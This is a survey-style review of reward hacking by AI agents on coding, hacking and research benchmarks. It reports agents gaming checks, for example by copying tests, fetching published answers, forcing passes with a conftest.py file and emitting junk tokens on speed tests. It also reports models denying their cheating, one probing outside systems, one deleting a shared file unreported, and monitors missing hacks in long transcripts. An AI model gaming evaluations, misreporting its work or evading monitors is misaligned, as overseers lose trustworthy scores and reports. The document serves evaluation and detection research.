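SWE-bench Verified was a large manual repair of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems reviewed independently by three software engineers, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company later stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

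This time the best published score had almost stopped rising, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. For the audit that Rajan cites, it picked 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour the description didn't mention. Including a few with other faults, 82 problems were faulty, which is 16% of the full benchmark even if every problem outside the audit was sound.

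More reviewing could repair those tests, but OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers in training, which reviewing could not fix. Deleting a leaked file from a task environment does not remove its contents from a model that has already learned them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every problem in the benchmark, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems.

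The two faults also make each other worse. A test that requires a function name the problem never mentions fails most honest solutions but passes a model that remembers the original fix. The score on such a problem measures memory more than skill, so a developer who uses it to choose between models favors those with more exposure to the benchmark. This went unnoticed, or at least uncorrected, for about 18 months while companies cited the benchmark in announcements of new models.

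OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, though its own probing found some contamination there too, in fewer and milder cases. SWE-bench Pro has since needed maintenance as well, and Morph records that Scale AI released a second version with 642 validated public tasks in September 2026. In the longer run, OpenAI favours problems that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade. This reduces leaks but requires people to do scoring that the benchmark had automated.

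### Terminal-Bench and the need for someone to look

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer, rely on its active community of users. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers asked the company OpenBlock in September 2025 to resubmit results for its agent OB-1, which had run with altered time limits. OpenBlock did so promptly, and by 10 September OB-1 was back at the top of the leaderboard.

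Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, from April 2026, reports a more serious finding about OB-1, whose program contained encrypted solutions to benchmark tasks. The earlier correction of the time limits had not addressed this problem. The maintainers removed OB-1, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The update lists two other cases that users had identified. QuantFlow's agent Pilot had copied each task's tests into its working environment, which the company called an accident. In several runs, ForgeCode's agent had downloaded a solution from the internet into its own instructions file, and the maintainers changed those scores to zero.

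Under the new rules, an attempt scores zero if the agent finds a solution online, and the whole entry is removed if the developers alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks. Developers must now submit a full log of every successful attempt. An AI judge checks the logs, and its decisions can be appealed. Against cheating by developers, though, the maintainers have only simple configuration checks, and they say they still depend on the community to detect it afterwards.

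*Every benchmark is broken*, an independent audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, reports that the benchmark's 89 tasks received an average of three hours of human review each before release, or about 270 hours in total. The maintainers also had an AI agent try to cheat on every task. The auditor later gave each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests to Claude Opus 4.5, a model that did not exist when the maintainers built the benchmark. It flagged 15 tasks for weak tests. After checking these by hand, the auditor dismissed two as false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three more. In one of the other ten, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website. The environment already contained finished copies of the files, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so an agent could pass by copying them.

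The audit describes a similar result for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions with over 1,000 specialist contributors and $500,000 in prizes. Researchers at FutureHouse later estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

The auditor asked for a version of Terminal-Bench that changed only the faulty tasks, so that developers would need to rerun only those. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe such a release. Their audit combined automatic checks with a model judge and found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, which they corrected in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The scores of 19 agents then rose by up to 12 percentage points, while their ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The defects therefore mattered little for identifying the best agent, but they mattered more to anyone who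 had trained on the old scores or used them to estimate what agents can do, because the benchmark had been failing some agents on work they could do. Terminal-Bench 4.0 again includes fixes to individual tasks.

### What careful review involves

Some of these repairs came from checking the tasks themselves, but others began with someone reading a transcript, the record of a run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* mentions thousands of transcripts from the institute's safety tests, many of them dozens of printed pages long, and describes an analysis of 6,390. If each ran to 30 pages and a page took two minutes, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read all 6,390.

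Reading only a sample of transcripts takes less work but misses rare exploits. CAISI found that o3 successfully looked up newer code on 2 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. A person who read 50 of those transcripts at random would have had a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Even for an exploit in 5 of the 498, the chance would have been 41%.

CAISI therefore had language models read all the transcripts and people check what the models flagged. The models' instructions, described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, listed the known kinds of cheating for each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. Staff deliberately made the first versions oversensitive, because reviewers could discard false alarms but would never see cases the models missed. Staff saved their own verdicts to test later versions, and when the reviewing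 models disagreed, staff rewrote the unclear rule. Giving the models each task's intended solution also helped, particularly on hacking challenges, where a correct solution and a shortcut can look alike.

CAISI reported few successful cases, and people confirmed each one. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 found published answers three times and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with code that would not work as a real repair. CVE-Bench, which asks agents to attack a server through one particular vulnerability, checked only whether the server had failed, and several models brought it down by other means. Failed attempts were much more common than successes, so a count of successes understates how often models look for a way round the task. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed some cases.

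To fix what the review found, CAISI had to judge which legitimate uses of the internet mattered enough to keep, and it could not settle that from logs. Blocking the internet would have stopped models from looking up answers, but models in these tests most often used it to install ordinary software. On security tasks, agents also read documentation, as a human specialist would. CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline and lets agents in security tests install packages and visit a short list of approved sites. It plans to revisit this decision as it watches what models try to access.

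A task's instructions also have to rule out cheating without ruling out legitimate work. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench forbade agents from looking up further information about the vulnerability, which also kept them from downloading the program's source code, a normal step in security research. The new prompt allows the source code but forbids published analyses of the vulnerability. CAISI says evaluators must enforce such a rule, or models that ignore it will score higher than those that follow it.

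The review also found an inconsistency in test setup rather than an exploit. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, so their scores were not comparable. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether to allow internet access, and CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts that others had published.

### Repairs in scientific and engineering search

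When maintainers repair a benchmark, everyone who uses it benefits, but in scientific search each new problem tends to need its own evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues prepared 67 problems for AlphaEvolve, spending up to a few hours on a typical one. They found that the choice of verifier strongly affects the results. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later AlphaEvolve project, leaves it to the mathematician to design scoring programs that reflect the intended mathematics.

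The verifier that checked a function only at separate points shows why this takes mathematical knowledge. Suppose the function must be positive everywhere and the points are a distance $h$ apart. Doubling the number of points halves the gaps but leaves the same loophole in each. If the mathematician knows that the function cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance, they can close the loophole by requiring a value of at least $Lh/2$ at every checked point. Every location is within $h/2$ of a checked point, so the function cannot fall below zero in between. But the stricter rule also rejects valid functions that come close to zero, and the best solution may be one of them. Reducing $h$ means fewer valid functions are rejected but requires more computation.

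Sometimes developers replace the evaluator altogether. Rainbow Teaming, a system from 2024, evolves prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses, to find the model's weaknesses. Its first evaluator was a classifier, and the search favoured prompts whose responses the classifier rated most likely to be unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the search began producing text so unusual that it fooled the classifier as well as the target model. The classifier marked safe responses as unsafe, and the collection filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched from a judge that scores each response to one that compares responses, which Samvelyan described as more resilient, though without giving error rates. The search can still optimise against the new judge.

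Pourcel and colleagues made a narrower change to ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. The writing model had started to add comments listing skills the code did not use, and the labelling model included those skills in its labels. The researchers removed the comments before passing the puzzles to the labelling model. This prevented the mislabelling they had seen, but a misleading variable name might have a similar effect.

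In both of these cases the damage was useless data. A controller for the plasma in a fusion reactor caused more concern, because it had already run on the real machine before anyone noticed the problem. It kept the plasma stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put the equipment under mechanical strain. The reactor's engineers knew never to use the coils that way, but nobody had written this into the objective. The engineers asked the AI researchers not to run the controller again, and the researchers retrained it without access to those coils.

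*SEIS* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows the cycle through a whole engineering project. The researchers had AI agents speed up mini-sglang, a program that runs language models for users, in a series of two-hour sessions that each built on earlier code. Four times, a version of the program passed the checks then in force but broke something those checks did not cover. The researchers, not the agents, found the faults and revised the evaluation, though the paper suggests that agents could do this in future.

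The researchers first tested the model's abilities with multiple-choice questions, which they scored from the probability of each option. Computing those probabilities takes one pass over the prompt, whereas writing an answer takes a separate step for each token (a word or part of one). One engine gave the same probabilities as the original engine on every question but did worse at writing out solutions to mathematics problems. The agents had changed the code that generates tokens, and the multiple-choice test never ran that code. The researchers switched to tasks with written answers.

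The speed test had a different gap. It generated outputs of a fixed length and ignored the end-of-answer signal, so an engine that could no longer produce that signal still passed. When the researchers gave the engine ordinary problems, every answer ran to the maximum length. They added short requests that had to end normally, and this check later rejected 14 of the 480 sessions in the main experiments. So a check added to fix one failure can also catch later failures of the same kind.

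Another engine saved time by reusing stored information from earlier requests, but some of that information was out of date. The engine ran normally when one prompt was repeated but could hang on a series of different prompts. The researchers then added varied requests to the speed test that agents could run themselves. In a later run, an agent encountered the same fault and fixed it without help.

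These additions still missed some faults. The researchers kept a final set of accuracy and speed tests out of the agents' feedback, and these tests exposed problems in engines that had passed every check during development. Two of the 24 final engines lost almost 30 percentage points on a test of finding information in long inputs. Another had measured 2.39 times as fast as the original during development but was slower than it on new requests.

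The final tests also missed one fault. Some engines saved time by computing only part of the model's vocabulary, which made the remaining tokens impossible to produce. One left out about 39% of the vocabulary, yet its score on mathematics problems fell by only 1.36 percentage points, within the 3 points the researchers allowed. The problems were in English and had numerical answers, so they needed few of the missing tokens. The researchers found the omission by reading the code, and the fastest engine alone contained changes to 30 files.

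## Can exploitation be detected automatically after a model has run?

CAISI used language models to flag suspicious transcripts, and people then confirmed each case. A fully automatic detector would have to confirm cases itself. Moya and colleagues proved that it cannot do this from the evaluator's output alone, so every working detector adds knowledge that the evaluator lacks. Some detectors use extra tests or a list of files that agents must leave alone, while others use a model's understanding of the task or a fact about which changes to the task should make no difference to a correct answer.

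### Held-out tests, file checks and model judges

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) ran three common detectors on the same submissions and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Gemini CLI (Google) each attempted 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, the test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit all of these files.

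*Held-out tests* are tests that the agent never sees. Gabor and colleagues set aside 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. A program that just stores the visible answers should fail them. Across the three agents, 14 submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were partial solutions that handled many inputs but not all, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Some bad work passed both sets of tests, including three of Claude Code's partial solutions, because the hidden tests came from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

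A *file check* flags any change to the test cases or the testing script. It misses answers stored in the solution itself, and a changed file does not prove that the agent gained anything. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Gemini CLI deleted the testing script five times and edited it once, but its solution was correct in all six cases. Gabor and colleagues suspect that the model deleted the script because it had been trained to clean up its own temporary files.

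The *model judge* read the problem and the agent's final code and decided whether the code was a hack, a partial solution or a legitimate attempt. Codex and Claude Code produced 12 hacks in 308 submissions. GPT-5, acting as judge, missed two of the 12 and wrongly flagged three of the other 296. The much older GPT-3.5 missed half the hacks. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, which the judge could not see. The true miss rate may be higher, because people reviewed only submissions that at least one detector had flagged, apart from some spot checks.

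Even a low false-alarm rate causes a lot of work when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with an evaluation of GPT-5 by the research organisation METR, which used longer tasks and found 18 hacks in 789 runs. The miss rate there was also one in six, but the false-alarm rate was 4.6%, so a reviewer would receive about 15 real cases and 35 false alarms.

The other nine problems in EvilGenie had tests that were wrong or that accepted only one of several valid outputs. Codex stored test answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. The sample is small, but it suggests that tests that reject valid work can also provoke hacking, since an agent may have no other way to pass.

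### Cheating or honest failure

An agent can get a higher score than it deserves through mistakes as well as cheating, so a monitor that treats every inflated score as cheating will raise many false alarms. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to test whether model judges can tell mistakes from cheating. An agent must match customer orders to delivery records, and its score is the share of orders on its own list that it has marked complete. It can raise that score without doing the work by removing orders from the list or marking them complete.

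Suppose two agents are each given six orders. One tries all six, gets three wrong and marks all six complete. The other handles three correctly and removes the rest from its list. Both score 100% despite handling only three orders correctly, but only the second has manipulated the score. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying its actions, undoing any known manipulation in the final state and recomputing the score. If the score fell, the manipulation had raised it.

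In 60 runs, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, made 14 attempts to exploit the score and had 35 honest failures. The same model did poorly as a monitor. With one prompt it caught 4 of the 14 attempts and flagged none of the honest failures. With another it caught 13 but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task itself, caught 9 attempts and flagged one honest failure, though its true accuracy is uncertain because there were only 14 attempts to find. A program that checked for the two known manipulations did better than either model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm.

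A model judge is more useful if it can also recognise manipulations that nobody has listed. Kezendirane tested this with a trick not named in the program or the prompts. An agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50%, but if it adds two orders nobody asked for and completes them, it has completed four of six and scores 67%. Gemini usually described the extra orders accurately, but it flagged none of the first five runs and none of 25 new ones, even though its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

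The small model flagged all 25 of the new runs and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders. When given extra evidence about each step, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs. This was one artificial task with weak agents, so the rates may not carry over to others. Still, the result shows that a monitor can describe an exploit correctly and fail to classify it as one. It also shows that a correct flag can come with a false explanation, which would lead a developer who used it to repair the evaluator to fix the wrong thing.

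### Long transcripts

Kezendirane's runs were short, at most 30 actions each. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on much longer runs in which agents did machine-learning research, such as training a model to be as accurate as possible. Its benchmark, HackBench, contains 169 runs on 13 tasks, and the monitor must identify exactly which commands in a run were cheating. The median run has 264 commands and over a million characters of text, and the median number of cheating commands is one.

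Many of the hacks look like ordinary work to someone who does not know how the task is scored. In one, an agent added the held-out test data to its training data. In another, the agent had to make a language model produce text faster, and it returned meaningless tokens whenever it detected the speed test. The measured speed rose from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

Li and colleagues inserted most of the benchmark's hacks because agents in their early trials rarely cheated when told not to. A language model wrote cheating commands into a real run, then edited the later output to match their effects. Two other models checked each result, and people settled disagreements. This process produced 128 runs. The other 41 contain natural hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol found and people confirmed, so the benchmark lacks any natural hacks that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

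Li and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of flagged commands that were really hacks, and *recall*, the share of hacking commands that the monitor flagged. The *F1 score* combines them and is high only when both are high. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision, 73% recall and an F1 of 65 out of 100 across runs. The F1 scores were 61 for Muse Wonder, 53 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 for GLM-5.2.

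These monitors might do better if they only had to flag whole runs, because finding the exact command is harder than noticing that a run contains cheating. But every run in HackBench contains a hack, so the scores do not show how often a monitor would accuse an agent in an honest run, which matters most when cheating is rare. Longer runs also seem to make monitors less reliable. Kezendirane cites an experiment by Martin and Roger in which monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

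### Re-testing on an equivalent task

For some tasks, a program can expose a logical hack without a judge or a list of known exploits. It changes the task in a way that should not make a correct answer fail, then checks the answer again. For the sorting function from the start, doubling every number in a test list should double every number in the output. A working function passes this check, but one that has stored the answers for the original list fails.

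*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several trains and the cars they pull, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual verifier checks only that the answer gives every train the right label. Some models therefore skipped the rule and listed the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). The verifier ran as written and accepted these lists.

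Helff and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by giving every train and car a new name, leaving colours and other features unchanged, and checking the same answer against the renamed puzzle. The red-car rule still works, but a list of train names fails because its names no longer match any train. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so outsiders can apply it to models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches disguised lists, such as a GPT-5 answer that looked like a proper rule but whose conditions only named individual cars.

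On the 250 hardest puzzles, the original verifier would have scored GPT-5 nano at about 77%, well above the much larger GPT-5, which scored about 50%. GPT-5 nano found a genuine rule for 3% of these puzzles and took a shortcut on another 74%. In 1,000 puzzles, it took 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 took 4. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts in GPT-5 mini, which took none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

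Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because models they believe had no such training took none. Two Olmo models with this training also took none, so the comparison is imperfect. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward began to diverge from performance on renamed puzzles after about 250 steps, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renaming check as the reward, there was almost no gap.

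Of the methods here, this one comes closest to detecting logical hacks automatically, and its false alarms should be rare because renaming cannot turn a correct rule into a wrong one. But it detects only shortcuts that depend on names. An answer that listed the full description of each eastbound train would pass both checks without finding the pattern. The method also requires a change that is known to leave correct answers correct. Such a change is easy to find for sorting and for these puzzles, the only kind of task Helff and colleagues tested, but much harder to find for a repair to a large software project, where correct behaviour may depend on details that look arbitrary.

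### Planted loopholes

Designers can detect exploitation without interpreting an agent's behaviour by planting a loophole, such as hidden solution files, and recording whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method for text games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* later extended it to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the later benchmark, a script adds an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each task, and monitoring software logs every access to these files.

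In tests without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. In tests with a vague warning against exploiting vulnerabilities, agents cheated more on harder tasks, and half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of the run. A developer could therefore stop many of the hacked runs early.

A log entry proves that the agent opened a file, but not that it copied anything or knew it should not look. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, reported this in its final message and offered to redo the work without them. The tests still leaked, so the score is unreliable, but disclosing the leak is quite different from hiding it.

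The method also detects only the use of loopholes that its designers planted. An agent that exploits a weak test without opening the folder counts as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds on cheating. A model's cheating rate on one kind of loophole also poorly predicts its rate on others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which uses tasks that no honest solution can pass, so any pass must be an exploit. Four of the models tested on the planted files cheated on 78–100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on at most 2% of EvilGenie tasks. Of these four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

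### How estimates depend on the detector

Audits of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, have produced very different estimates of how often agents cheat. CAISI found cheating in about 0.3% of its logs. A later audit called Meerkat found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found it in 78 of 210 successful runs, or 37.1%, when agents were given no instruction against cheating.

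Kouremetis and colleagues, at the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 challenges under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs. They discarded one faulty batch and analysed the remaining 1,495. A model judge first read each transcript. It often missed brief signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so a program then searched for suspicious patterns, such as a web search containing the name of the hacking competition. The judge reconsidered any run that only the program had flagged, because an innocent command can match a suspicious pattern. A person then decided any cases that were still unresolved.

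Of the three percentages, CAISI's is a share of all runs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. Dreadnode's 78 cases are 15.4% of all runs without a warning, or 33.0% if failed attempts count too. Meerkat counted a search as cheating only if the agent found a published solution, but Dreadnode counted any search that was clearly looking for one. Dreadnode also gave its agents web-search tools and no rule against using them to look up answers. The models and runs differed as well, so the audits do not show how much each factor contributed, or that cheating became a hundred times more common.

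Dreadnode's figures should also be read with care as a measure of ability. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges but cheated on 11 of those 19, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated 2.4 times. But when they told it not to cheat, it passed 20 without any detected cheating. The model could evidently solve most of the challenges honestly, so its eight clean passes understated its ability far more than the raw score overstated it.

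### Telling models not to cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues compared two warnings against cheating. The standard one told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the test system. The severe one listed forbidden actions, said that the evaluation was monitored and threatened automatic failure. Both reduced cheating, and models solved more challenges honestly.

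| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Successful runs with cheating | Challenges solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

The rise in honest solutions suggests that models had often cheated on challenges they could solve. Under the severe warning, eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. The warnings mainly reduced web searches, which fell from 161 runs to 25. Runs in which agents searched the test system for answers rose from 15 to 29 under the standard warning and to 20 under the severe one.

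Kouremetis and colleagues found no measurable downside to the warnings, but the results for individual models are less clear. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges honestly under the standard warning and 14 under the severe one, a larger change than the difference of four the researchers attribute to chance. With 22 models, one such drop could still be luck, or the severe warning may have discouraged some legitimate work.

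In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, a vague warning that the task might contain a vulnerability cut GPT-5.6 Sol's exploitation rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, and telling it not to open solution or test files cut the rate to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was higher with the vague warning than without it, at 59.8%, and was still 16.3% under an explicit ban on reading the folder. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the files, but its reasoning suggested that running them might be allowed. Specific warnings worked best overall, but a designer who can name a loophole can usually close it. The vague warning is the more realistic test because it is the only kind a designer can give about loopholes nobody has found.

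### Rates for current models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a model to monitor its own hacking tests for cheating and, like Dreadnode, counts failed attempts to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) treats such rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

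AISI also asked the models whether they had cheated. The models did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much better evidence, since it often did not mention the cheating. When a configuration error made a challenge impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. A security alert on those systems revealed the attempt, an example of detection from records the agent does not control. For its published results, AISI still has people review transcripts.

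The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, also lists 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

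Gray Swan counts more than exploits of a score as cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan's rates are therefore not directly comparable with Dreadnode's or AISI's, but they differ enough within its own test to show that a capable model need not cheat often.

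### After a run is flagged

A developer who finds a cheat still has to decide what to do with the run. For Claude Opus 4.8, accepting every pass gives a score of 19 out of 23, and scoring the cheated passes as failures gives 8. Running the challenges again with the standard warning gives 20. Scoring cheats as failures makes sense as a penalty, but a repeat run measures ability better. In training, a developer can discard a flagged attempt or penalise it. However, a penalty makes the detector part of the evaluator, and the model may then learn to evade the detector.

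Detection also leaves the loophole open, so the detector has to work every time an agent exploits it. If a judge misses one exploit in six, as GPT-5 did in EvilGenie, training still rewards the ones it misses.

Agents that share their work can also learn a cheat from a submission that a detector has rejected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' earlier submissions. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated. When Vaid changed only the label, from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied the cheat. Evolutionary searches and teams of research agents often keep shared records of past submissions, so their developers need to remove a detected cheat from the record as well as deny it a score. They also need to repair the evaluator before another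 agent finds the same loophole independently.

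## Can loopholes be found before any model is run?

Auditing an evaluator lets developers repair loopholes before an agent finds them. An auditor can read the evaluator's code for flaws or check how it scores submissions of known quality. Neither method requires running the model under evaluation, although the auditor is now often a model itself.

### Reading the evaluator's code

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took the first approach with AI benchmarks. Its system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent (Claude Code in the experiments) through three stages.

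In the first stage, the auditing agent maps the evaluation. It finds the scripts that start a run, the scoring functions, the task files and the environment where the tested agent works. It then marks every place where something the tested agent controls, such as a file or an answer, reaches the evaluator.

In the second stage, the auditing agent scans for eight classes of flaw. It records where each flaw is in the code, how severe it is and which tasks it affects.

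In the third stage, the auditing agent builds a working exploit, a program that runs the benchmark through its official entry point and aims for the highest score without solving any task. The program must not change the evaluator's code before the run, and it may use only the information and actions that a model would have in a real run. The auditing agent then checks the exploit against these rules and lists the tasks on which it worked. A working exploit is important because anyone can check its score, while a claim that some code is flawed is hard to verify.

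In SWE-bench Verified, for example, an agent can change every test result to "passed" by adding a nine-line file called conftest.py. The benchmark runs the agent's patch and the tests in the same container, an isolated software environment. It restores the original test files before running the tests but leaves new files in place, and the program that runs the tests automatically loads any settings file named conftest.py that it finds.

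The audit gives an example of each class:

| Flaw class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in the same container |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains all 5,000 answers for one of its applications |
| Remote code execution | AgentBench runs some agents' answers as Python code on the grading side |
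| Judge prompt injection | WebArena pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking where it begins and ends |
| Weak string matching | On many WebArena tasks, an answer that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes if the right number is among them |
| Evaluation logic gap | MLE-bench returns no score if its grading code crashes, and later code does not treat a missing score as a failure |
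| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the final reward from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one of its containers administrator rights and control over the host machine's other containers |

Wang and colleagues also turned these classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. Its seven groups of questions cover isolation, input handling, model judges, scoring, evaluation logic, permissions and trial attacks before release. Some checks take little effort. One is to run an agent that returns nothing on every task, because any task that gives it points has a logic gap. A similar check would have exposed the flaw in the GenProg sorting tests, which gave full marks to an empty list. Another check is to ask what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scorer reads.

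### The audit of ten benchmarks

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, the exploit passed every task in the database section but scored below 90% overall.

A few flaws accounted for most of the exploitable tasks. In six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was poor isolation or reliance on output that the agent could change. Such a flaw usually affects every task, and an agent can exploit it without reading the task. Logic gaps and places where the evaluator runs agent-controlled code were more numerous, but they usually needed a separate exploit for each task. Fixing 50 of these might therefore lower the exploitable share of a benchmark less than moving the tests out of the agent's container. BenchJack can also patch the flaws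 it finds, but how well the patches work depends heavily on the benchmark's original design.

The exploits confirm only the flaws they use, so some of the 219 findings rest on the auditing agent's judgement. The near-perfect scores show how far a benchmark can be exploited, though models may rarely exploit it. CAISI's review of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, for example, found only a handful of successful cheats. But a benchmark that anyone can pass with nine lines of code gives little protection against a model that has learned to look for loopholes.

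### What static rules find and miss

Some of these flaws are easy to find with static rules, which search code for known patterns without running it. For example, a simple search finds every use of Python's eval() function, which runs text as code, and the auditor then only has to check whether an agent can control that text. Other rules find containers with administrator rights, answer files in folders the agent can read, and result files it can overwrite. BenchJack includes more than 30 custom search rules and several analysis tools for such patterns.

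Wang and colleagues found static rules least effective against judge prompt injection and gaps in evaluation logic. The MLE-bench flaw shows why, since catching an error and returning no score is ordinary programming. It became a flaw only because code elsewhere treated a missing score as acceptable. Often the flaw is a missing check. The scheduling evaluator that accepted one transaction out of 100 contained no suspicious line for a rule to match. An auditor must know the task to notice such a gap.

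BenchJack therefore uses its static tools as aids and relies on the coding agent to compare the code with the task. The agent can recognise a missing check that no rule describes, but it is not guaranteed to find every missing check.

Rajan's later attacks on newer benchmarks suggest that logic gaps are outlasting simpler flaws. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task once with the information an agent would have and once with the tests as well. It found confirmed exploits for only 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1. When Rajan asked for attacks on the machinery that runs the tests, the only success was a mathematical proof that switched off part of the proof checker. The model found exploits for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing. One of the tasks was to write a program that rewrites database queries, and the exploit was a table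 of the 16 queries in the tests. These rates are lower bounds, because a stronger attacker or more attempts might find more exploits.

### Feeding the evaluator wrong answers

An auditor can also look for logic gaps by fuzzing, which means generating many altered inputs and checking how a program handles them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applied this to checkers for mathematics, tool calls (structured commands that an AI system sends to other software) and code. The fuzzer generated known types of wrong submissions, such as a tool call with the right fields and wrong values, and gave each to a deliberately faulty checker and a strict one. The strict checkers accepted none of them, while the faulty ones accepted 83.2% of the wrong mathematical answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs.

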